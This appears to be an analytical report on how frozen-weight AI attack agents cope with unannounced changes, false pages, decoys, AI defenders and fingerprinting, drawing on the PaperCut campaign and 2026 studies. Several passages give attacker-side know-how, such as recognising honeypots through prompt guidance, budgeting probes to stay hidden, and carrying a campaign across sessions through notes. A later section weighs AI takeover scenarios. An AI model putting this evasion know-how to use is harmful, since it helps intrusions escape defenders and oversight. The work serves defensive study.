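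Language models cannot explain most of the decline in Mandiant's average time to exploit. It had already dropped by 58 days by 2023, before models were finding flaws in real software. A negative time to exploit is evidence about zero-day attacks, which happen before there is a patch for the attacker to compare with the old code.

None of these statistics would reflect the PaperCut campaign. Each measures the first attack on a flaw, or something close to it, and somebody was already attacking PaperCut when the patch came out. An attacker who breaks into 440 servers four days later doesn't change the time to first exploit. The CISA figures also cover only flaws published up to mid-July 2026, before that campaign and the release of GLM 5.3.

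Lbath and colleagues offer two readings of the flat records. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without falling further behind, or attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. Google Threat Intelligence Group is more definite in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), stating that AI is already measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The experiments and the PaperCut campaign show that an attacker can exploit a flaw before defenders patch it, even with a model that had no information about the flaw from training. Weekly counts of break-ins after a patch would be a better guide to how often this happens than the date of the first break-in.

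## What web access cannot supply

The PaperCut attacker needed an advisory and two versions of a program, and anyone could download all three. Other facts about a target are not on any web page. Even when a page exists, an agent may not look for it, may misuse it, or may find a false page instead. The attacker then has to learn by trying things on the target, where defenders may notice.

### Changes that nobody announces

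A web search will not find a firm's private rule about opening payroll records at three in the morning. An attacker could buy the same security product and study its standard settings, so the rules that stay secret are mostly the ones the firm wrote for itself, and a firm that never changes the standard settings has few of them.

Online services can fix flaws silently too. When the security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, GitHub fixed its own servers within six hours, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. It then searched its records for the unusual trace that any use of the flaw would have left, and found none. Because the servers were already fixed, Wiz's public account of the flaw was useless for attacking GitHub's own site. Customers who run GitHub's software on their own machines had to install a published upgrade, so attackers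 could study the change and try to exploit the flaw on machines that had not yet been upgraded.

An embargo, in which maintainers keep a flaw private while they prepare the fix, keeps a change silent only for a while. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) gives the dates for the OCaml flaw that Anil Madhavapeddy wrote about. Somebody reported it on 11 August, and the maintainers posted a fix for public discussion three days later, on 14 August. The release followed on 20 August, so for six days anyone could read the fix but users had no release to install. Willison (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes for that type of flaw about ten minutes after the fix appeared. This could be partly coincidence, because scanners look for common types of flaw all the time. But attackers could plausibly have reacted that quickly, since according to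 tl;dr sec, Madhavapeddy's own agent built an exploit from a vague description in less than a minute.

Delays in the public registers also hide some published fixes. Nick Craig-Wood maintains the file-copying program rclone, which received about 20 reports of flaws through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. He says, in comments quoted by Willison, that getting a CVE number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes without one. An agent or a defender searching by CVE number would miss these fixes for most of a month, but an agent that reads the release notes would not.

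### Knowing when to search

Suppose a museum closes for repairs after a model's cutoff. If someone asks whether the museum is open, the model searches and finds that it is closed, but when asked to plan a five-day tour of the region, it may include the museum without checking.

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) measured this in *BlindToChange* by testing eight leading models from the first half of 2026 on public figures who had died or left office between February and June. For each person they wrote a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive, and a request for recommendations to which that person had been an obvious answer. They kept a request only if the model recommended the person all three times it was asked with search switched off, so a model working from memory would score zero.

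With search on, the models nearly always answered the direct questions correctly at high reasoning effort. On the requests about people who had died, the median drop with the companies' own search tools was 27.5 percentage points, and 40.5 points at low effort. For people who had left office, the drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points.

Most of the failures on deaths occurred because the models didn't run a relevant search. In a second set of runs, all eight models used the same harness, which stated the model's cutoff and told it to search for anything that might have changed since. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three-quarters of these failures involved no search that could have revealed the death. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 23% of the requests involving deaths. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time. GPT-5.4 at high effort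 searched almost every time and scored 94.5%.

Like the request for a tour, an order to break into a company doesn't mention what has changed, such as the login system the company replaced in May. This omission probably affects attacks less. The models checked on officeholders more readily than on deaths, perhaps because officeholders change so often, and software versions change even more often. A harness can also check for changes directly every day, as the exploit_agent framework does for security updates. An agent is most likely to miss changes in things that rarely change.

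Having its own notes can also make an agent less likely to check for changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task in a small calendar, task-list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service and set a similar task. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old field but ignored the people listed in it, so the agent booked a meeting with nobody invited.

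With incomplete documentation, agents new to the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with current experience in all of them, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, the new agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. Experienced agents consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. They reported 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation as successes.

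Xu and colleagues designed their services to hide errors, and several of the six models were small, cheap ones. If a login page rejected an old password, an agent would learn of the change at once. But if the defenders' change produced no error, an intruder's agent could still be relying on Monday's notes on Thursday and telling its operator that all is well. Making the agent inspect the result of each action fixed the problem in the experiment, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

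### When a new page contradicts old knowledge

A model that finds the right page may still answer from what it learned in training. A 2021 study found that models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, while a 2024 study found that they followed it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the documents differed in quality and that the results also depend heavily on whether the model has already committed to an answer.

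He tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and gave each model a sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered from memory | The same, well-known facts only | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
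| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Following the sentence was a mistake in this test, but the same habit helps an attacker who has an outdated model and an accurate advisory. The two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, almost never resisted a document they saw before answering. They resisted about 15% of the time when their own answer was already in the context, and nearly 30% of the time if the fact was well known. An agent that writes its plan before reading the advisory is therefore more likely to stick to its old knowledge.

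Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared 31 open models and found that larger ones tended to rely more on memory. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the table above gives no sign that the trend continues in the leading models. Just rephrasing the question also changed, by 95 percentage points, how often one of the 31, Qwen3-14B, answered from memory rather than context.

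Accepting a new fact is easier than using it properly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write code for 270 functions that had changed or appeared after their cutoffs. Of the programs that at least tried to use the new version, 42.6% ran when the model had only a short description of the change, and 66.4% ran when it had the full documentation. Falling back on the old usage was a minor cause of failure to adopt a change, accounting for 16.4% of cases, while leaving the function out accounted for 42.1%. These models are now old, and a current agent would run its code and correct the errors.

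Newer models can still fail to use a new fact when they answer. In one of Phukan and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a page stating that Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister until 2026, then recommended him as the sitting prime minister. *STALE* (2026) describes an assistant whose memory included a user's move from Seattle to Austin. It could identify the user's current city, but it gave advice for Seattle when a question assumed the user still lived there. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* that models fail in this way when a problem takes several steps, partly because they reason badly even with facts they have accepted.

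An intrusion also takes many steps, so this could hurt an attacker. But direct evidence from security suggests the harm is modest, at least for patches, since both GPT-5.6 and the PaperCut agents made good use of patches placed in their context.

### False pages and booby-trapped code

Criminals have published fake exploits for years, hoping somebody will run them. Datadog Security Labs traces the research on this to a 2022 paper from Leiden University. *SecurePoC*, by El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, warns that a public exploit isn't guaranteed to do what it is supposed to do, and offers a tool for spotting malicious ones.

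In late 2025 the security company Kaspersky found 15 GitHub pages that advertised exploits for software flaws then in the news but instead installed WebRAT, a program that steals information and gives its operator remote access. Generative AI had apparently helped write the pages, and the victims may have included other criminals, according to TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories*. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) notes that the campaign had earlier targeted video-game players.

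A later campaign, ChocoPoC, stole passwords from people who test software for flaws. Expert Insights' *Hackers Hide Password Stealer Malware In PoC Exploit Code* (2026) blames the time pressure on researchers to try out new exploits. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) adds that the exploit was genuine, so a researcher who checked that it worked would have noticed nothing wrong.

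There seems to be no public case yet of a false page or exploit misleading an attacker's AI agent. Experiments suggest that misleading one would be easy if the subject were recent. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short news-style passages containing a false answer to a question. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. When the passage about a recent event was true, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 86.9% of the time, so it accepted true and false news at about the same rate.

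The cutoff itself helps defenders here. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger models may resist a planted document better because they compare it with what they learned in training, but training taught them nothing about events after the cutoff. Telling GPT-5.1 to check that a passage was trustworthy lowered its error rate on recent events only from 92.0% to 91.2%. An explicit warning about misleading passages helped o4-mini somewhat more, cutting its error rate on the newest questions from 82.3% to 75.2%.

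Lai and Huang's models were given a single passage with no source and could not search further. A real agent can compare several pages or run the code to see whether it works. The PaperCut agents' trial runs would have exposed a fake exploit. Testing doesn't expose a trap like ChocoPoC's, but there is little to steal from a disposable machine with no passwords on it. An attacker can also avoid other people's exploits by working from the software maker's own patch, which is much harder to fake.

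Defenders also cannot plant false web pages freely, because other defenders read them. A false advisory that led attackers to target the wrong software version would also lead administrators to patch the wrong machines. False information inside a company's own network, such as a decoy server, does not have this drawback.

### Traces and closed networks

Searching also gives other parties information about the searcher. The search provider receives the query, the software's maker may record who downloads an old version, and a company that hosts a model receives everything in the model's context. A hosted model may also refuse to help, as Claude Fable did when Madhavapeddy asked it about the flaw in his own project. A model running on the attacker's computer sends nothing to its developer, but its web searches still reach a search provider.

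Little published evidence shows how often such records have exposed an attacker, and they are unlikely to do so before an attack. If 10,000 people download an advisory in its first week and ten of them are attackers, an alarm on every download would be false 999 times in 1,000. The records are more useful after a break-in, when investigators know which hour and which files to look at.

Some networks, such as those that control factory equipment, allow no outside connections. An agent inside one cannot search the web, and malware that depends on a hosted model stops working. These limits have little to do with the cutoff, since the attacker could have read everything public beforehand. But the agent's information starts to go out of date once it is inside, much like the notes in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

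### What it costs to find out by trying

An attacker can learn some things about a target, especially about its staff, by reading the web without touching the target's systems. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that web-enabled agents collected personal information with a precision of up to 95.9% and raised the click rate on links in deceptive emails by 47%. To learn about silent and observable changes, the attacker has to probe the target by doing something to it and seeing what happens.

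If defenders notice each probe independently with probability p, the chance that all n probes go unnoticed is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of noticing each probe | Ten probes all unnoticed | Fifty probes all unnoticed | Most probes that leave a 90% chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 20% | 11% | about 0.001% | none |

Like unpatched flaws, probes are probably not independent, because some firms have people reading the alerts and others don't. Suppose half of all firms never notice a probe and the other half notice each one 10% of the time. The average detection rate is still 5%, but an attacker who probes each firm fifty times stays hidden at about 50% of firms instead of 8%.

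An attacker with thousands of targets and nothing to lose can ignore most of this. If each probe has a 5% chance of being noticed, fifty probes at each of 1,000 firms would go unnoticed at about 77 of them, and the attacker loses only the others. Silent changes therefore protect the firms that make them and send this attacker on to the rest. But even with one probe per firm, at least one of the 1,000 firms is practically certain to notice, and if that firm shared a warning, the others could block the attacker too. The warning would have to reach them within minutes to stop a campaign as fast as the PaperCut one.

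An attacker who must stay hidden in one particular network has to choose probes carefully. *ERRAND* (2026) offers a model of the problem, though its agent is an ordinary one doing ordinary work. The agent has fixed weights and starts with a briefing of facts, each of which can become false and later true again. If a fact becomes false at rate λ and true again at rate μ, the chance that it is out of date after t days is

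q(t) = λ / (λ + μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t))

Suppose a company closes 1% of its open remote-access routes each day and reopens 0.25% of its closed ones. A route the attacker knew to be open has about a 9% chance of being closed after 10 days and a 42% chance after 60.

Suppose also that trying to use a closed route exposes the attacker 20% of the time, while a cautious probe exposes them 5% of the time. After 60 days, going ahead without a probe carries a 0.42 × 20%, or 8.4%, risk of exposure, so probing first is safer. After 10 days the risk is only 1.9%, so going ahead is safer. Old information therefore makes a careful attacker probe more often. Some facts need no separate probe because the steps the agent has to take anyway show whether they still hold, but those steps don't test facts they don't rely on.

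By the table, this attacker gets two probes at a 5% risk each, and current agents may not use them well. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited a belief that a newer record had overruled, and one check would have revealed this. Xu and colleagues report that agents with two checks rarely used one on the outdated belief, while agents with four did so in 88.7% of cases.

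## Response procedures and defenders who act during the attack

A probe that defenders notice does the attacker little harm unless somebody acts on it. What happens next depends on the response procedure, the steps a defender takes after suspecting an intrusion. The general steps are public and have hardly changed since 2012. The details that decide how an intrusion ends are specific to each defender, and newer models have no more information about them than older ones.

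### Which parts of a procedure go out of date

Suppose the person on duty in a hospital's security team sees an account copying patient records at two in the morning. They disconnect the machine and call the team's manager. The team then disables the account, replaces every password the intruder could have seen, removes whatever the intruder installed, and rebuilds the machine from a clean backup. Security teams call these stages containment, eradication and recovery.

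The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out these stages in detail in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide and is described in its change log as a "full rewrite", but its recovery steps are nearly the same. The 2012 guide lists restoring clean backups, rebuilding systems, replacing altered files, installing patches, changing passwords and tightening the network's outer defences. The 2025 guide lists all of these, widens the last to security controls in general, and adds that a team facing a very skilled intruder may have to replace the hardware too. A model trained only on the old guide could therefore predict almost every recovery step in the new one.

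The rewrite mostly changed what the guide covers. The older version explained how to detect, analyse and handle an incident. Nelson and colleagues leave most of that out because the details now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, to maintain in a single fixed publication. They also say that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

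This supports premise 2, that defenders keep changing their habits, but only for the local parts of a procedure. An attacker would have to learn those parts in other ways than from a public guide:

| Part of the procedure | Example | How an attacker could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| General steps | Isolate the machine, replace passwords, rebuild | From training data or any public guide |
| Thresholds | Twenty failed logins in an hour raise an alarm | By setting off the alarm, if the response is visible |
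| Timing | If the person on call doesn't answer within 15 minutes, ring the manager | From internal documents, or by watching how fast defenders react |
| Authority and contacts | The night shift may disconnect any server except those in intensive care | From internal documents |
| Decoys | A fake administrator account that nobody should use | By using it |

The 15-minute figure is an example NIST gave in 2012, and each organisation sets its own. Training data normally contains only the general steps, which old and new models were both trained on. The cutoff therefore matters even less here than for patches or detection signatures.

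An outdated procedure is mainly a problem for the defender. CISA publishes sample response procedures that Nelson and colleagues recommend to other organisations. In 2026 it emerged that a CISA contractor had left dozens of the agency's internal passwords and keys in a public GitHub repository for almost six months. CISA quickly acknowledged a warning about the leak but took more than 48 hours to cancel the keys, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. Its own procedure did not cover incidents involving GitHub or other cloud services. CISA's logs showed no loss of customer data, but an intruder as fast as the PaperCut attacker could have done a great deal in those two days without knowing CISA's procedure.

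CISA found similar weaknesses at another federal agency, where intruders had used a flaw disclosed weeks earlier. According to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*, the agency had outdated response plans that it had never tested. This delayed outside help and restricted access to important security tools during the investigation. The agency also did not review its alerts continuously.

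Software can respond faster than people. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools do some containment automatically, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, while still letting people choose actions manually. An AI agent could go further and decide for itself what to change during the attack.

### An AI defender against an AI attacker

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested this in cyber ranges, practice networks built for people to attack. The attacker was always an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a starting address but no network map or passwords. The researchers first let it attack undefended networks, then added a defending agent that could change settings, replace passwords and block connections. The defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

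In the two simpler networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, short hidden texts that prove it reached a machine. In the other two, the researchers counted the machines it fully controlled.

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise network | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
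| Military exercise | All 15 machines in about 48 h, over five sessions | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 100% to 0% in both of the simpler networks, but its detailed results show that fall only in the six-machine network. The larger one started at 20 of 30 flags, before any defender arrived.

A single defender with full access to every machine produced the zeros in the first two rows, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41 per session. Putting one defender on every machine worked equally well. A defender confined to one machine achieved little, because the attacker went through an identical machine next to it. The attacker still collected four of the six flags in the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 in the large one.

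Speed explains much of the defenders' success. In the small network, alias2-mini finished securing the machines in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus in 4 to 15, while an unopposed attacker needed 29 minutes to get its first flag. In the larger network, the defenders' firewall settings made every server unreachable. The researchers scored only flags, not whether ordinary users could still do their work, and a hospital, for example, could not block access to its records for long.

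The enterprise network had about 20 machines, and the attacker discovered 13 of them. The Opus defender replaced all the passwords for the company's central account system and blocked thousands of login attempts, but it left the default passwords on the system that monitored the network. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands, and then took control of the network.

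With a defender, the attack took three times as long and reached 6 machines instead of 11. Both differences are uncertain because they come from single runs. In another undefended run, some workstations crashed and the attacker also ended up with 6 machines, after about five hours. In the defended run, the attacker had copied the credentials for the company's whole account system within about four and a half hours, and much of the extra time came after that decisive step.

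The smaller defender detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and removed malware from an earlier intrusion that Opus had left in place. It then failed to replace any passwords, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine. The result was the same as having no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that they wrote the instructions for Opus and never adapted them to the smaller model.

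In the military exercise, the defended runs were much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed without opposition, because the researchers stopped them when the attacker was no longer making progress. The attacker had taken over three machines in an undefended session of about four hours, so a fairer comparison is three machines against none in the defended runs. The smaller defender put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, which failed mainly because of strong passwords and other existing protections. The Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later.

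The experiment measures the value of having somebody competent act during an attack. It isn't evidence that defenders gain from having been trained later, because attacker and defender had the same cutoff when Opus played both sides. The defender's advantages were a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools, plus a 30-minute head start in the enterprise and military networks. Real defenders have most of these, but they don't get a warning that an attack will begin in half an hour.

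It probably overstates that value. The attacker had instructions to be stealthy but set off thousands of alerts, and a quieter one would have been harder to stop. The authors also have a commercial interest in the paper's conclusions that practice networks need AI defenders and that smaller models like alias2-mini can be competent ones. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two harder networks.

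### What the attacker learns on the way

The password that the attacking model found in the monitoring records did not exist when the attack began, so the model could not have learned it in training. It read the password into its context and used it a little later. A frozen model can learn almost any fact about a target this way, including a silent change, if it reaches a place where defenders have written the change down.

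However, an attacker that learns a route is closed may still not find another. In the military exercise, after the Opus defender blocked the attacker, the attacker spent six more hours trying other approaches and wrote two new tools, but gained no machines in that time.

The agent's context also fills up. If each action and its result take 2,000 tokens and the agent acts once a minute, a million-token context is full after 500 actions, or a little over eight hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran into this limit in sessions longer than eight hours. The harness replaced older parts of the record with a summary, which left out passwords and details of machines the agent had already examined. The agent then repeated scans and attacks it had already carried out.

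Each repeated scan takes the attacker time and gives defenders another chance to notice. The agent starts each new session with only what it or its operator saved. The researchers had the agent save its findings in a separate file for each machine, which reduced the loss of information but did not eliminate it.

### Notes that outlast a session

In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents used notes to continue an attack across sessions. The attacker left a folder of working files open to the public, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reconstructs the work from them. A series of dated files recorded what the agents had finished, what was blocking them, what to try next and where to find the results. One file, updated throughout, served as the handover from each session to the next. The attacker's server also held Hindsight, a program that gives AI agents a lasting memory, though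 the files don't show exactly how the attacker used it.

The notes recorded failures in enough detail to act on. After a large run on 1 September, one file listed 291 failed targets by cause, and later runs treated the groups differently. Some servers had failed only because they required an encrypted connection. Once the tools could detect this, the next run completed eight more targets. A newer version of the tools had also lost an earlier repair, which a later check found missing and restored. A model without notes could not have known that the repair had existed.

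Ordinary programs did the repetitive work, including up to 100 rounds of retries on as many as 200 targets at once. Blackpoint Cyber thinks the AI contributed mostly by working out why something had failed and changing the tools. A person was involved throughout, interrupting scans and giving instructions, and the company says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation.

Defenders can use the same method. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with frozen weights a memory that started empty. After each successful attack, the same model, called separately as a judge, diagnosed the failure, and the system wrote a general rule to the memory. The agent then received the most relevant rules with each new task. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read. Their success rate fell from 49% to 0.42%, and the agent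 completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

That agent improved because the judge identified each failure. Error messages helped the PaperCut tools in a similar way. An intruder who trips a silent alarm gets no such message, so the step will be recorded in the notes as a success and repeated in later sessions.

Another weakness of notes is that people can read them. Blackpoint Cyber learned the attacker's targets, methods and plans from the files that had kept the campaign going. If the model had stored the same experience in its weights, investigators would have learned much less from a copy of the weights.

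### Campaigns of weeks or months

The files that Blackpoint Cyber describes cover about four days. The longest run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* lasted 22 hours, and the longest with a defender present lasted 12 hours. There seems to be no published test of a frozen model working for weeks against defenders who keep changing things, so it is still debatable whether notes are enough for a long campaign.

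One argument that written notes are enough is that a long campaign consists of many short tasks. An agent that has to get into one more office network needs a few pages about that network, not everything learned during the campaign. Notes also don't degrade over time, and many agents can share them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents will share memory stores as they begin to learn on the job, and cites coding agents that read a shared notes file as an early example. Companies also manage projects lasting years despite staff turnover, largely by writing things down.

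Notes, however, record facts better than skills. If defenders adopt a new kind of security product, an attacker may need thousands of attempts to learn how it reacts, and training can turn those attempts into a habit while a written summary can't. Notes also go out of date, and Xu and colleagues found that agents with outdated experience did much worse than agents with none. An agent could recheck its notes, but each check would mean probing the defenders' systems, which could alert them.

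For theft or extortion from ordinary organisations, notes are probably enough, because many of them change slowly and the attacker can move on from those that don't. Against a capable opponent over many months, the facts an attacker's model lacks may matter less than the opponent's newer models. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. An attacker that kept the June version for a year would face defenders using models that are more skilled and have newer knowledge, and notes could not fully make up for that difference.

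This is relevant to an attempted AI takeover, in which an AI system tries to seize lasting control from people. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. If AI becomes very good at finding software flaws, he argues, software makers will use it to remove them before release, so computer security should eventually favour the defender. He admits that most experts are less optimistic.

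Buterin's objection is to a scenario in which the AI's abilities grow quickly and a more powerful system replaces it. The objection would be even stronger against an attacker with frozen weights, because the defenders would improve while the attacker did not. But a takeover attempt might be over in days, before anyone had trained a better defender, or go unnoticed for so long that nobody saw a reason to respond. Buterin also thinks defence is unrealistic if one side gets very far ahead. Frozen weights would therefore be a serious handicap in a slow, visible attempt by a system whose rivals were nearly as capable, but a much smaller one in a fast or hidden attempt.

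### Decoys

Defenders can also give the attacker false information. A decoy system, or honeypot, imitates something worth attacking but has no real use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured what decoys add to ordinary security. A small language model tried to export protected records from a test service, 20 times under each of three conditions. When the service leaked a real key, the model got the records every time. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model never got them. When he put a fake key where the real one had been, the model again got nothing. It used the fake key in 19 of the 20 attempts, and the service cut it off each time. The decoy revealed who was attacking but prevented no thefts beyond those already prevented by closing the leak.

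The alarm can work quickly. In a separate trial, an attacking program logged in to a decoy, and its next request for the records was refused about 0.3 seconds after the login began, even though it held a valid key. All 100 requests from a legitimate program went through.

Whether a decoy works depends heavily on its placement. In an earlier trial, another small model ignored every decoy because a real leaked key was easy to reach. Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. One had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and the service blocked it. As more companies let AI agents work on their networks, touching a decoy will become weaker evidence of hostile intent. Both of Ghifiardi's models were far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

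Other decoys are meant to keep the attacker occupied. *AgentTrap* (2026) presents one that adjusts its answers to what the attacking agent has done so far, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes another system that adds fake files and services during the attack. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes sending everything a confirmed attacker does to an isolated copy of the application, where even a working exploit does no harm. NIST's 2012 guide already included the idea of diverting an intruder to a sandbox. Both that guide and its 2025 version warn that the intruder may reach other systems while defenders watch, so defenders should ask their lawyers first.

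These systems exploit the attacking model's ability to learn in context. Whatever the decoy displays enters the model's context as information about the target. If the model then writes a fake password into its shared notes, the password can mislead every agent that reads them days later.

An attacker can prepare its agent to recognize decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, compared two versions of an attacking agent across three models and eleven network set-ups. The versions differed only in their prompts. Both received the raw results of their probes, but one was also told how to interpret known signs of common decoys. This guidance raised the share of decoys correctly identified from 19% to 97%, and the version that received it mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

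The signs appeared about equally often in both versions' results, but the first version rarely recognised what they meant. Researchers had published many of these signs years earlier, so the models' training data may well have included them. If so, the knowledge in the weights was not enough, and the models usually needed a short explanation in the context to recognise what the signs meant.

How well an agent recognises decoys could greatly affect an attacker's choice of targets. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a count of industrial equipment on the internet in which about one in five apparent devices was a decoy or otherwise abnormal. Suppose an attacker examines 1,000 devices, of which 200 are decoys. An agent that recognises 19% of the decoys still has 162 on its target list, about one target in six. An agent that recognises 97% has 6 left, fewer than one in a hundred, but wrongly skips about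 6 real devices. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent with a limited budget can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is worth more effort.

Recognising a decoy saves the attacker time but often doesn't prevent an alarm, because the agent has to probe the decoy to recognise it. Defenders learn little from one more probe on the open internet, where automatic scans are constant, but they learn a lot from one inside a company's network. Agents also may not avoid the traps they recognise. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites research by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps after saying that they had recognised them.

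Even the suspicion of decoys can slow people down. In a study of 130 professional security testers, those told there might be decoys made less progress and spent more effort, although they could not reliably identify the decoys. If AI agents react the same way, an attacker who warns its agent about decoys will trade some speed for fewer mistakes.

Defenders also have to keep their decoys up to date. A published method for recognising a decoy works until the operator changes the detail that gives it away. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one common decoy without triggering its health check, and made another report false information. An earlier internet survey found 7,605 decoys that could be identified with a single message, and their operators had not updated 27% of them for at least 31 months. A model whose cutoff was a year ago could have more information about such a decoy's faults than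 its operator does.

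## Training detectors on a known model's outputs

Decoys can also show defenders which model is attacking. Once a model is on sale, defenders can run it thousands of times, record what it does and train a detector on the recordings. The model finished training before the detector existed, so its weights contain no information about the detector. If the defenders keep the detector private, a web search won't reveal it either.

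Every copy of a model also has the same habits. Human intruders each write and work differently, but the hundreds of agents in the PaperCut campaign all ran on DeepSeek models. If a detector recognises a given model in half of its sessions, more or less at random, it is practically certain to recognise at least one of 300 copies sent by an attacker. But a detector that was not trained on that model's outputs may miss all 300, because they share the same unfamiliar habits.

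Fingerprinting means working out from behaviour which model or harness is carrying out an activity. It identifies the attacker's software but reveals little about the person using it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that AI agents could make the people behind attacks harder to identify, because investigators have often told hacking groups apart by their habits, and groups that use the same agents will come to share those habits.

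### How Shibboleth recognises a model

A defender normally sees only the requests, commands and login attempts that reach the target. Unit 42 identified one attacker's model and harness this year because the attacker had left session logs and settings exposed. Shibboleth, the system presented in *Say Shibboleth* in November 2026, does not need access to an attacker's logs or settings. It uses decoy services that give an attacking agent a reason to write something.

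One decoy imitates a server that issues access keys for electricity substations. To connect, a visitor must state which model it runs on. Before releasing a key, the server requires several short texts, such as an entry for the operators' log, much as a real company might before a technical change. It rejects texts that are too short or repeat an earlier one.

Shibboleth then turns the writing into numbers. It cuts each text into fragments of two to five characters, so that "roll" gives "ro", "ol", "ll", "rol", "oll" and "roll", and counts them, giving little weight to fragments that occur in almost every text. The average of these weighted counts over all the texts in a session is the session's profile, f. The defenders have already let each known model attack the same decoy a few times and averaged the results into a stored profile, T. They subtract the overall average, μ, from both, which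 removes what all the models have in common, and compare the remainders by cosine similarity:

similarity = (f − μ) · (T − μ) / (|f − μ| |T − μ|)

The similarity is 1 if the two remainders point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two fragments, "roll" and "veri" (as in "rollback" and "verified"), and a session's remainder is (0.5, 0.1), meaning it has more "roll" than average and slightly more "veri". Model A's stored remainder is (0.6, −0.2) and model B's is (−0.3, 0.5). The similarity is 0.87 with A and −0.34 with B, so Shibboleth attributes the session to A. The real system does the same calculation with a very large number of fragments.

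### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack task, mostly in three popular harnesses. Shibboleth identifies a model by its stated name if that name looks valid, and otherwise by its writing style. The table shows the share of sessions in which Shibboleth identified the model correctly on the two decoys that collect text.

| Evidence | Substation server | Decoy change-approval desk |
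|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88% | 90% |
| Style only, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Style only, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
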